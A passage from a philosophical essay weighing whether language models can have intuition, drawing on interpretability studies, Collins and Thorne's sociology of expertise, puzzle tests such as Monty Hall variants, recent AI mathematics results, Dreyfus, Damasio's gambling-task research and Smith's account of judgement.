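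*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in further forward passes that take the answer as input. These passes may construct a plausible story from the answer alone, or they may draw on the real cause without mentioning it, and the text would be the same either way. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation behind "95" and showed that the model's explanation disagreed with it, but they did not trace how the model produced the explanation.

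Models sometimes state their reasons correctly. In another test, the same researchers described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active in the model although the prompt never used the word. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. When the model went on to explain its answer, it named preeclampsia, which agreed with the trace, though this was a textbook case.

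Researchers disagree about whether models can report on their own workings more generally. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an accurate self-report is not enough to show introspection, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design, only because it learned to say so. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal state and identified components that affect whether the model reports the change, so some reports do depend on its internal state. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) asks whether training can make a model's explanations match its mechanisms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that models trained this way describe their own internals better than other models can, but attributes the advantage to architecture, because a model already works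 in its own internal format. On that view, a model could learn to describe its method of addition in much the same way as an outside researcher does.

### Whether the valuable part escapes every rule

Haiku's method for small sums can be described in two sentences, even though the model does not give that description. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that human-readable rules can never describe what makes language models valuable. If a set of such rules described everything a language model does, it would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist, and rules cannot capture whatever language models can do beyond expert systems.

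The argument is weak where it relies on expert systems. These programs contained what specialists managed to say in interviews and what programmers had time to write down. Their failure is good evidence about that way of building programs, but little evidence about rules that nobody wrote.

A language model is a finite computation. It multiplies and adds numbers of limited precision and applies a few simple functions in a fixed order, and a person could carry out any of these steps on paper. Written out, the steps are a complete set of rules that matches the model on every input. If these rules count as human-readable, Cheng's argument implies that a language model is weaker than itself, which is impossible. If they do not, because nobody could take in billions of them, then Cheng needs to show that every set of rules a person *could* take in is weaker than a language model. That may well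 be true, but the history of expert systems does not establish it.

Even if it is true, it would show only that rules cannot capture the whole model. Rules could still capture some of the valuable parts. Addition is valuable, for example, and a short program adds long numbers perfectly where the models in *AI-rithmetic* fail. Goldberg's short equations for clinical judgement also captured something valuable.

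Cheng's second argument is that tacit knowledge is tacit because rules are discrete, while skill consists of continuous quantities that all depend on one another. The example is Cook Ding, from the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, who cuts up an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment earlier. Collins attributes the cyclist's difficulty to the speed of calculation, but Cheng considers the mismatch between rules and skill a more fundamental obstacle.

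But physicists routinely write equations for quantities that depend on one another, and Cheng's argument works only if mathematical formulas count as discrete tools. Language models also run on digital computers, which store every weight as a finite string of ones and zeros. If discrete systems could not have such abilities, language models would not have them either. Cheng also grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the cook's skill, but later says that writing the skill down is impossible in principle.

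The more modest claim that a summary short enough to read will lose something still holds, because Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. How much the summary loses, and whether that matters, will vary with the task.

### Whether it counts as knowledge

Some philosophers would accept the results of the tracing experiments but still deny that they reveal knowledge. On a traditional view, knowing something requires a justified true belief, and a belief requires concepts. To know that Paris is the capital of France, you need some idea of what France is and what a capital is. A mechanism that turns "the capital of France" into "Paris" may have neither concept. Gareth Evans argued that people can use a belief for many purposes, while tacit knowledge of grammar, for example, serves only to produce and understand sentences.

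Budding acknowledges these objections but does not try to refute them. She keeps the word "knowledge" because Davies and AI researchers use it, and restricts her claim to the role such structures play in causing and explaining behaviour. This limit is reasonable, but it means her argument cannot settle whether models know things in the fuller sense. If the objection rests only on a lack of concepts, it also applies to native speakers, who follow rules of grammar for which they have no concepts, yet people still commonly say that they know their language.

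In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of machine understanding. At the lowest level, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified this feature, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, and even named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such a feature performs many of the functions of a concept, but they warn that the tools for finding features sometimes pick up statistical artefacts.

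At the next level, a model connects concepts into facts, or keeps track of a changing situation as the Othello network does. At the highest, it finds a principle behind many facts. Their best example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. So 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues found that it had come to treat each number as an angle and to add angles with the school formula

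cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

The model used several circles turning at different speeds, and their combined signal singles out the right answer. It had replaced memorisation with a general method that no one had supplied.

Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that models understand as people do. Large models usually solve a problem with many rough methods at once, as Haiku does with its sum. Even the Othello network seems to work out the board from many local rules, some of which apply only when a disc has just landed on a particular square. Philosophers of science often say that deep understanding rests on few principles, and some critics deny that models understand anything because they rely on so many separate rules and methods. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need few principles because they can keep so little in mind at once, a limit that networks don't share.

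The critics have a point about explanation, and a patchwork of patterns may also fail on unfamiliar cases that a principle would cover. But their objection is weaker against machine intuition, because chess masters also rely on a huge stock of patterns and people still credit them with intuition.

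## The view that expert judgement lives in communities and models only have its written record

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that knowledge belongs to groups, and that a brain mostly extracts it from the groups around it. Most accounts of expertise place a chess master's patterns in the master's head, which he thinks overlooks where expertise comes from. If he is right, a network could store far more patterns than any physicist and still lack a physicist's judgement, because it has never belonged to the community of physicists.

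Collins and Thorne apply this idea to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). Their main example is a group of physicists who decided not to read something.

### A paper that nobody followed up

Late in 2010, a university physicist whom Collins calls John Clapham sent him an article from the journal *Progress in Physics*. Collins had spent decades among the scientists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. Their detectors look for tiny changes in laser light sent through a vacuum. Clapham argued that this could never work, because an effect would appear only if the light passed through a material. If he was right, a billion-dollar international programme could not succeed.

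In *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, Collins (2014) reports emailing the article and a questionnaire to a dozen physicists in the field. Of the ten who replied, two had heard of the journal, one had heard of the author, and none knew the article or meant to study it further. Yet it did not look like a crank's work. One physicist called it professionally done and added, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

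Collins compiled eight reasons for ignoring it:

1. Training directs physicists' attention to some literature and away from the rest.
2. The style seems wrong.
3. They have never heard of the journal.
4. They have never heard of the author.
5. They have never come across this article or similar ones by him.
6. He has little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The article and the journal keep citing the same small circle of authors.
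8. It is a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks are past their "sell-by date".

Collins added the point about attention himself, and the physicists supplied the rest. Collins and Thorne count nearly all of these points as tacit. This is easy to accept for style, but less obvious for "never heard of the journal", which looks like a fact anyone could state. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, the working-paper version of his study, Collins explains the difficulty using himself as an example. He had not heard of the journal either, but he could conclude nothing from this because he did not know which journals a physicist would normally have heard of. Judging that an author has accomplished little likewise requires a sense of what counts as a lot.

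The citation pattern comes closest to a written rule, since a program could count how often authors cite themselves. But someone would have to decide how much self-citation is too much, and one of the physicists pointed out that Collins cites himself about as often as Clapham does. Collins could recognise the "sell-by date", and he had guessed how the physicists would react.

Collins and Thorne overstate how much of this is tacit. The physicists wrote down their reasons when asked, and some had looked things up. One skimmed the journal's website and found that its editors often refereed the papers. They could not easily pass on how to weigh such facts. An experienced physicist from another field, for example, searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

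None of the ten tried to refute the article in detail, though one theorist thought his own earlier calculations already ruled it out. One physicist had a folder of about 800 papers he still wanted to read. Another said that finding out whether Clapham had seen something everyone else had missed would take "an enormous effort". They were judging how to spend their time, and they knew they might be overlooking an unknown Einstein. In this case they were right, since the detectors picked up their first gravitational wave in 2015.

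Nobody gave Clapham's article to a language model, and the physicists answered the questionnaire years before ChatGPT existed. The You On AI Encyclopedia's entry *Collins and Thorne (2026)* describes a specific test of reasoning that the models could not reproduce, but Collins and Thorne report no such test using the article.

So the claim that a model could not make this judgement is an inference. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" in written sources, where respectable physicists hardly ever discuss detectors without a vacuum. They reply that physicists would not judge whether something matters by how often people write about it, because that would rule out every new idea. But discounting a paper because its author is unknown also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Software already does some of this sorting too. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating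 the Horae*, describes how arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before publication, filters submissions with very little human intervention, which significantly harms authors whose work it keeps out of the main categories. Clapham's forty most recent submissions there had all landed in "general physics", a category that physicists take less seriously and that a machine could read as easily as they can.

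Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, questioned models about gravitational waves. ChatGPT agreed with the experts on basic questions, which the researchers attribute to the dominance of mainstream science on the internet. When they set up a version to treat fringe papers as authoritative, it repeated the fringe view fluently. This is a good reason to be careful about who configures a model. But the model was following instructions, so the result does not show whether it could have recognised the papers as fringe.

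In another, more telling test, they asked a panel of models to write up a supposed discovery, in which a neutron star of ten solar masses spirals into a black hole of a thousand. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the American detector, LIGO, could not pick up a system that heavy. A physicist would probably have stopped at once. But the limit on neutron stars is in print, so the models that missed it failed to use written knowledge, which is different from lacking unwritten knowledge.

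### From talk to print

Collins and Thorne begin their explanation with how scientific knowledge develops. At first, hardly anything is written about a new idea. A small group of specialists who trust one another argue about it, mostly face to face. Collins and Thorne count emails between people who already know each other as part of this conversation. Most new ideas are abandoned at this stage, as they should be. The rest reach preprints and journals, and a few become so well established that nobody disputes them.

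Their example is the laser from Collins's study in the 1970s. It ran on high-voltage pulses from a capacitor about the size of a car battery. A circuit diagram shows how the parts connect, but not where to put them. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand such a heavy part on the bench, and the laser would not work. Groups with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the top electrode. This kept the lead between them short, which mattered because a longer lead has more inductance and so resists sudden changes in current more strongly. Someone who had spent time with such a group would copy the frame and might succeed without knowing anything about inductance. The explanation became widely understood and appeared in print only later.

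On this account, a language model has access to what experts write but not to the talk that comes before it. Its answers are sound where writers largely agree and unreliable where the writing is sparse or contradictory. Models seem to get cleverer over time only because the writing has changed or developers have corrected particular answers by hand. They never catch up entirely, because new knowledge keeps arriving as talk.

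Others reach a related conclusion without relying on closed groups. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) say they think it is a mistake to discuss large models as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), one of those colleagues, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" and places them in the tradition of writing and printing.

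The laser example shows only that some knowledge is late to reach print, since a model can now read about the lead. Collins and Thorne rely on the examples of the physicists and Clapham for their stronger claim, that some judgement never reaches print in a usable form.

Collins's earlier work makes the stronger claim harder to defend. He has long argued that people can come to understand a field through its language alone, without practising it, and calls this interactional expertise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who tied expertise to the body, disagreed. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) uses the idea to explain how people whose disabilities keep them out of their society's common practices can still take part in its conceptual life. Collins is himself an example of interactional expertise. He is not a physicist, but after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed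 tests in which he tried to answer questions as one of them would.

If language can teach that much, it is not clear why written language should teach so little. Collins answers that the language has to be spoken within the group. But he also says that after years of talking with physicists he still could not judge papers as they do, because he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. A model has read far more physics than he has, but nobody has supervised its work in a laboratory.

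### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

If models improve only when the written record catches up, they should fail on a puzzle that nobody has written about. Collins and Thorne test this with the Monty Hall problem, named after a game show host. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept. Door A had a one in three chance of hiding the car, and seeing a goat does not change that, because the host can always find one to show. Door B therefore has a two in three chance.

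In 2023 Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta according to *How to outwit generative AI*, gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem he called "dumb", in which the doors were made of glass. The contestant can see the car, but ChatGPT still recommended switching. It later answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that the model had learned from online discussions of the glass doors or that developers had stepped in, but they have no direct evidence for either.

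Collins then tried a variation of his own, with ordinary doors and goats that defecate on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne concede that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Its success is also evidence against their explanation, because probably no one had posted that variation. The model had apparently carried something over from the version with glass doors.

In late April 2025 they tried a new prompt in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game, and the question is whether the contestant should switch. All 20 models on their panel answered yes. Several mentioned the apocalypse only to add that the logic still applied.

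Fourteen people answered the same question after hearing the original puzzle and its solution. Collins and Thorne discarded four replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the standard solution. The other ten people all considered that a goat, which gives milk and meat, might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stick with door A, which hides a goat two times in three. One person gave an even better answer, door C, where the goat was already visible.

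Discarding replies makes the people look more uniform than they were, although ten out of fourteen against none out of twenty is still a large difference. The set-up also helped the people, because anyone who hears a puzzle explained, and then hears it again with one odd detail, will suspect that the detail matters. The models were not wrong if the contestant still wanted the car, as one of the people pointed out, and two people wrongly put the odds at fifty-fifty. The test shows that the models of early 2025 did not take into account that the setting might change what the contestant wanted, but it does not show that they could not reason.

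Collins and Thorne expect models to pass the apocalypse version within a year or two, once people have discussed it in print. Passing then would not show that the models had relied on the printed discussion, because models that had become better at reasoning would pass too. A fairer test would give each new model an unpublished puzzle, which is roughly what Collins did with the dung.

They also describe a failure caused by too much writing, which machine learning researchers call overshadowing. When many people have discussed a question, the model gives the familiar answer even if the question has changed. Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a box may be alive or dead, but specified that the cat was dead when it went in. The model answered that there was a 50 per cent chance it was alive. When he asked how a farmer and a goat could cross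 a river in a boat with room for both, the model described several trips back and forth, as in the old puzzle with a wolf and a cabbage. Mind Matters (2025) reports a Monty Hall question with only two doors. The host shows a goat behind one, so the car must be behind the other, but ChatGPT worked through the usual probabilities and gave a nonsensical answer.

Overshadowing matters to the view that intuition is recognition. The fire captain's skill lay in noticing that a house fire did not behave like the ones he knew. A model that gives a dead cat an even chance of being alive has recognised the type of puzzle but missed the exception. Collins and Thorne's examples involve models from 2025 or earlier.

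### Feedback without a community

Training on outcomes that a computer can check does not depend on what anyone has written about the problem, so a model can improve while the written record stays the same. Collins and Thorne are inconsistent about this. In the body of their article they deny that the models' reasoning abilities are changing at all, but in the conclusion they allow that training may improve them and claim only that some apparent progress comes from changes in human writing. This milder claim is plausible, but it is much less of an obstacle to machine intuition.

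The strongest challenge to their view has come from mathematics. They write that models have reached PhD level in searching the literature but not in "original thought", and that models fail when a question has not been discussed in the written record. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, though human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. OpenAI's results in August included a theorem about quantum games, a problem that Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on as a graduate student.

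Then, in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the last, and that it has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages.

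Nobody had written these answers down before, so the claim that models only retrieve what people have written is wrong as it stands. The Riemann proof also does not fit Collins's account of how ideas become knowledge, because experts did not reach a consensus on its steps through argument, and nobody has read them all. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis.

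Collins and Thorne allow for success of this kind. In what they call hypernormal science, researchers agree so completely about procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles, limited only by time and resources. Their example is molecular biology, and they see no reason why machines should not contribute there. But they also say that wherever computers do contribute new knowledge, the field "must be close to being hypernormal". If a machine's success is what makes a field hypernormal, no success could count against their view. Mathematicians agree about what a proof is, but knowing the rules was not enough to disprove Erdős's conjecture, and the disproof used an idea from elsewhere.

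Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, give a better reason for treating mathematics as an exception: it is among the most formalised and best documented of the sciences. They wrote before the autumn's results, and their remark that major breakthroughs had yet to arrive no longer holds for mathematics, but their explanation does. A proof checker can determine whether an argument is valid regardless of who wrote it or where it appeared. Clapham's ten readers had no such check, which is why the journal and the author mattered so much to them.

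Even in mathematics, checking proofs does not determine which questions are worth asking. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told The Washington Post (2026) that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling a conjecture out of a box and trying to prove it. Alpöge's and OpenAI's best-known results answer questions that people had already marked as important, so they are weaker evidence about the ability to judge what is worth asking.

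### Letting models listen in

Developers could also give models access to experts' spoken conversations. Collins and Thorne expect models to handle speech well enough for this, and even imagine placing one among the gravitational-wave physicists to learn as Collins did. Their main objection is that it would be dangerous, because scientists control who takes part in their conversations and nobody would control what a model heard. That is a reason for caution, but not for thinking that the model would fail to learn. They also argue that the model would need structured teaching, with general training before it joined the specialist group, rather than a haphazard mass of recordings. Collins thinks such experiments could teach sociologists a good deal about how people learn.

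Some evidence suggests that conversations contain expertise that experts leave out when they write. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compares ways of responding to students' mistakes. When researchers had models put the experts' tacit knowledge into words and gave the results to GPT-4o, its responses beat the experts' own in two versions out of three. The version that used conversations scored highest on average. In one example, a response that relied on what the experts had written down themselves only restated the problem. Interviewers had similar success with the neonatal nurses. But the experiment did not test whether models can learn which papers a whole field ignores, and that kind of knowledge may be quite different from knowing how to help a student with a mistake.

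Knowledge from laboratory work would be harder to collect. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out that published articles almost never record what failed. Researchers pass this on over lunch or at conferences, so some of it disappears when a technician retires. They suggest comparing a model trained only on what worked in some field with one trained on the failures as well, which nobody seems to have done. They also suggest that AI tools could collect failures from electronic notebooks. They expect the obstacle to be partly commercial, because knowing what does not work gives a company or research group an advantage over its rivals, and so a reason to keep its records to itself.

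## The view that intuition needs a body, feelings or something at stake

Collins thinks a person can learn much of a field's judgement by talking to its members. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought skilled judgement also depends on having a body and using it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that bodily feelings steer people's choices, and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that real judgement requires caring about the world. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

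### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus first criticised rule-based programs. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he attacked researchers who assumed that a program could capture all human behaviour, and who therefore needed a theory of intelligence that left out the body. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing roughly like ours. Dreyfus did not think such a machine was impossible in principle.

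*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) uses the example of an adult learning to drive to explain why rules are not enough. The beginner gets rules such as "shift to second at ten miles an hour". Later the learner goes by the sound of the engine, which an instructor has to demonstrate because words can't describe it well enough. The competent driver has too many things to attend to, so he chooses a plan, takes responsibility for it, and is shaken if the car skids. The proficient driver simply sees that the car is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to decide whether to brake, while the expert slows down without deciding to.

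In this account, the driver's emotions help produce the skill. Success strengthens a response and failure weakens it, provided the learner is involved enough to feel the result. Learners who stay detached stop improving. Dreyfus supports this with descriptions of what learning is like, not with measurements.

Dreyfus explains chess skill much as Simon does, and adds that strong players can move every five to ten seconds without playing much worse. But Simon thought if-then rules could capture this skill, while Dreyfus believed experts make finer distinctions than any list of rules could contain.

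Dreyfus recognised that neural networks escape this objection, because nobody gives them rules and experience changes the strength of their connections without being stored as separate memories. He thought this a promising model of how the past shapes skilled perception, but he doubted that a network would learn the right things, because any two things are alike in countless ways. A network might group things by a resemblance that no person would notice, and nothing in the examples would show that it was wrong.

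Dreyfus argued that people generalise in similar ways because they have similar brains and bodies. Their bodies determine what they meet early and often, such as things within reach, and what satisfies them. A network without a body has no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no emotional response to failure. Dreyfus thought the odds were "overwhelming" that it would fail to see the similarities people see and would look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

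As a forecast about language models, this was wrong. The networks he had in mind learned from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of text written by people who have bodies. Those people have described the world in terms of what is near, heavy, slippery or dangerous, so a model can learn many of the similarities humans see from their descriptions. Human ratings of its answers then give it a rough substitute for human satisfaction.

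His argument still applies where people have written little down, as in the example of the fire commander and the spongy roof. But chess, one of his two main examples, now counts against it, since the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays at grandmaster level with no body and no feelings about losing. A defender can reply that driving on a wet road is different because the driver, unlike a chess player, can't be sure of the exact situation.

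### Can talk replace a body?

Collins objected that Dreyfus had confused the community with the individual. Human bodies have shaped the languages people speak, so a society of creatures with different bodies would talk differently. But it does not follow that each speaker needs a typical body. Collins pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was born blind, had cerebral palsy and could not use her hands. She learned most of what she knew from books that other people read to her, and she spoke intelligently about the world.

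Dreyfus replied that Madeleine had a body with an inside and an outside, was moved around by other people, and had feelings. Her case shows that a person can manage with much less bodily experience than usual, but not that someone could manage with none. It also doesn't commit Collins to the view that language models can have intuition, since he thinks they have not joined in any community's conversation.

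Connecting a trained language model to a robot would not settle the dispute, even if the model controlled the robot well, because Dreyfus's claim was about learning and the model would have acquired its knowledge of the world before it had a body. Researchers would have to train similar models with and without bodily experience to find out whether it improves their judgement on tasks such as spotting a dangerous roof. That comparison would still not test whether intuition needs feelings, since a robot can presumably fall without feeling pain.

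### Damasio and the four decks

Damasio developed his view by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intellect was largely intact, but Bechara, a member of Damasio's group, describes patients who can no longer plan a working day, who choose unsuitable friends and partners, and who lose money.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Experience links feelings to the outcomes of particular kinds of choice. When a person considers a similar choice later, the feeling returns, warning them if things went badly before and encouraging them if things went well. He thinks the patients know the facts but no longer get these feelings.

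His group tested this with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the set-up. A player receives $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. For every ten cards, the results are:

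A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Players do not know any of this, or that the game ends after 100 cards. The researchers measured the electrical conductance of the players' skin, which rises when they sweat. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask the players what they knew.

Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published the result in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). The Seattle Times (1997) reported that there were ten healthy players. By about card 50 all of them had a hunch that decks A and B were risky, and by card 80 seven could explain why. The other three never could, but still chose well. Before the healthy players could say that these decks were risky, they had already begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to take a card from one. The patients never sweated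 in advance, and even those who had worked out which decks were bad kept choosing badly.

The experiment seemed to catch a hunch doing its work before conscious knowledge arrived. But it relied on two open questions, which asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players knew more than such questions would bring out. They put the original questions to 20 students and much more specific ones to another 20. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimated how much it won and lost. From these answers the researchers calculated what the player should expect from each card:

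expected result = win − (chance of a loss × average loss)

If a player said that a deck paid $100 and lost $1,250 on one card in ten, for example, the expected result was −$25.

From the first questions after card 20 onward, most players' answers showed that they knew which decks were better. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Apart from one player who seemed to choose at random, only one player chose well without giving figures that could explain her choices, and she could give a reason in words. When Maia and McClelland used the original questions, they got much the same results as the 1997 study, so the difference probably came from the questioning. They also point out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

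This weakens the gambling task as an example of knowing more than one can tell, but Maia and McClelland claim no more than that. Players who can give a reason when asked may not have chosen for that reason. The same problem arises with a language model's account of how it added two numbers.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis was always about emotion, whether or not people are aware of it. They emphasize that some patients know which decks are bad and still choose them. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients may find it hard to drop a habit that was rewarded at first. The bad decks start well, and one of them wins nine times in a row before the first $1,250 loss. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, the patients played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answer that dropping a habit itself requires an emotional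 stop signal. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the rival explanation becomes part of it.

The sweating may reflect how uncertain a choice is rather than how bad it is. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the *good* decks had the most variable results, players sweated more before choosing from those decks.

Galang Lufityanto, Chris Donkin and Joel Pearson looked for unconscious emotion more directly in *Measuring Intuition* (2016). According to Live Science's *The Science of Intuition*, groups of about 20 students watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. A coloured square flashed on the other side of the screen. Sometimes it contained a pleasant picture, such as a puppy, or an unpleasant one, such as a snake, shown too briefly for the students to notice. The pictures made the students faster, more accurate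 and more confident, but only when their emotional tone predicted the direction of the dots.

This is better evidence than the gambling task that people can use emotional information without being aware of it. But the researchers had put useful information into the pictures, so the experiment shows that an emotional cue can help a judgement, not that a judgement needs one. Pearson's definition of intuition, as quoted by his university, UNSW (2024), is "the learned productive use of unconscious information for better decisions or actions", which does not mention feelings.

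Damasio's theory also leaves room for intuition in machines. He allows that a marker may work without reaching consciousness, and that the brain may sometimes imitate a bodily state instead of producing it, which he calls an "as-if loop". If so, what matters is a learned signal that marks options as good or bad, and a network can learn one. Maia and McClelland note that many theories explain unconscious learning by changes in the connections of a neural network, with no body involved. A lack of feelings also does not always make choices worse. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that their patients decide better than healthy people in some tasks.

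### Smith on caring about the world

For Smith, even a perfect signal for good and bad options would not be enough. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning from judgement. A system that reckons manipulates representations without understanding what they are about. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, Smith puts both rule-based programs and neural networks in this category. A system with judgement knows the difference between how things seem and how they are, cares which is right, and defers to the world when the two conflict.

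Lucy Keer's review, *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), quotes Smith's example of a computer that has to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A programmer could make the computer check the serial number, but that would only give it a more detailed description to match. Smith argues that the computer cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant. A person might miss the swap too, but on hearing about it would understand that the file had gone to the wrong place.

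A language model can also explain what went wrong with the file. Smith would reply that it doesn't matter *to the model* where the file went. In her memorial essay *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying that most computer systems "don't give a damn." She adds that, in her own view, chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

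It is hard to say what would count as evidence against this view. Training changes a model according to how well it performs, but Smith could say that the model's success matters only to its developers. Keer also cannot tell how much of his account describes a specific mechanism and how much leaves a gap for a future theory to fill.

Caring is not enough for *accurate* judgement, since the young Kahneman presumably cared about choosing good officers but still judged them poorly. Goldberg's equations show that caring is not always necessary either. But Smith means more by judgement than accurately answering a question somebody else has set. Smith also includes considering the consequences of an action and acting justly, which equations for sorting patients do not do.

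Mitchell predicts from Smith's view that machines cannot reliably handle situations outside their training. Angus Fletcher, who studies storytelling at Ohio State University, reaches a similar conclusion in a popular book, *Primal Intelligence* (2025). He treats intuition as an ability to spot exceptions to a pattern, which he thinks living brains have and computers lack. This fits the fire captain's case. But a network trained to predict has a basis for noticing exceptions, because it gives unexpected events a low probability. Models don't always use this information, as GPT-4o's answer about the dead cat showed, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture suggests that they sometimes cope well with new problems.

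### Hunches without the feeling

People who defend machine intuition can accept that human hunches come with feelings but deny that intuition requires them. On one version of this reply, the brain recognises a situation and the feeling is a by-product. On another, the feeling influences the choice, but only as a signal, and an unfelt signal could have the same effect. Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates shows at least that the feeling can occur without the skill.

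Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, makes a more general argument that can be applied to hunches. Masley uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like from the inside, and access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. A system could have the second without the first. Masley argues that thinking mostly doesn't depend on either kind, and that where it does, it needs only forms of access that current models can have. The essay does not claim that models feel anything.

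If this is right, a model could have every part of a hunch that affects the decision and lack only the experience. The gambling task does not show whether that is possible. Its healthy players had feelings, bodily reactions and a good deal of conscious knowledge at the same time, so researchers could not easily tell which of these improved their choices.

*Introspection, supervenience, consciousness, and the gut*, a newsletter essay from October 2026, argues that language models have no counterpart to large parts of the nervous system, including those people use to sense and think about their own bodily state. Many researchers believe this ability underlies human consciousness. The essay does not claim to settle whether models are conscious, and the missing parts may matter more for having experiences than for making good decisions.

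### Worse judgement, or not intuition at all

The claim that models judge worse because they have no body or feelings is about performance, and researchers can test it. Dreyfus argued for a strong version of it and was largely wrong about chess and language, though he may still be right about skills that depend on touch or on moving through a crowded street. Damasio's evidence comes from people who lost something their brains normally rely on, so a machine built differently need not have the same weakness.

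Whether a model's judgements count as intuition, however good they are, depends partly on what the word means. Someone who thinks a hunch has to be felt, or that a judge has to care, can accept every test result in the model's favour and still consistently refuse to call its judgements intuition. But that refusal gives no reason to expect the model to fail. Masley complains that people often deny that AI can "really think" and then conclude from this that it will never discover anything new.

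Smith's warning about relying on machines for decisions that require real judgement combines the two. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised and that, even if it is the right standard for intelligence, it is a less clear guide to when to use AI than he thinks. For example, a hospital choosing between a tired doctor and a program that cares about nothing still has to find out which of them misses fewer infections.

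## Whether models' fast answers resemble human snap judgements

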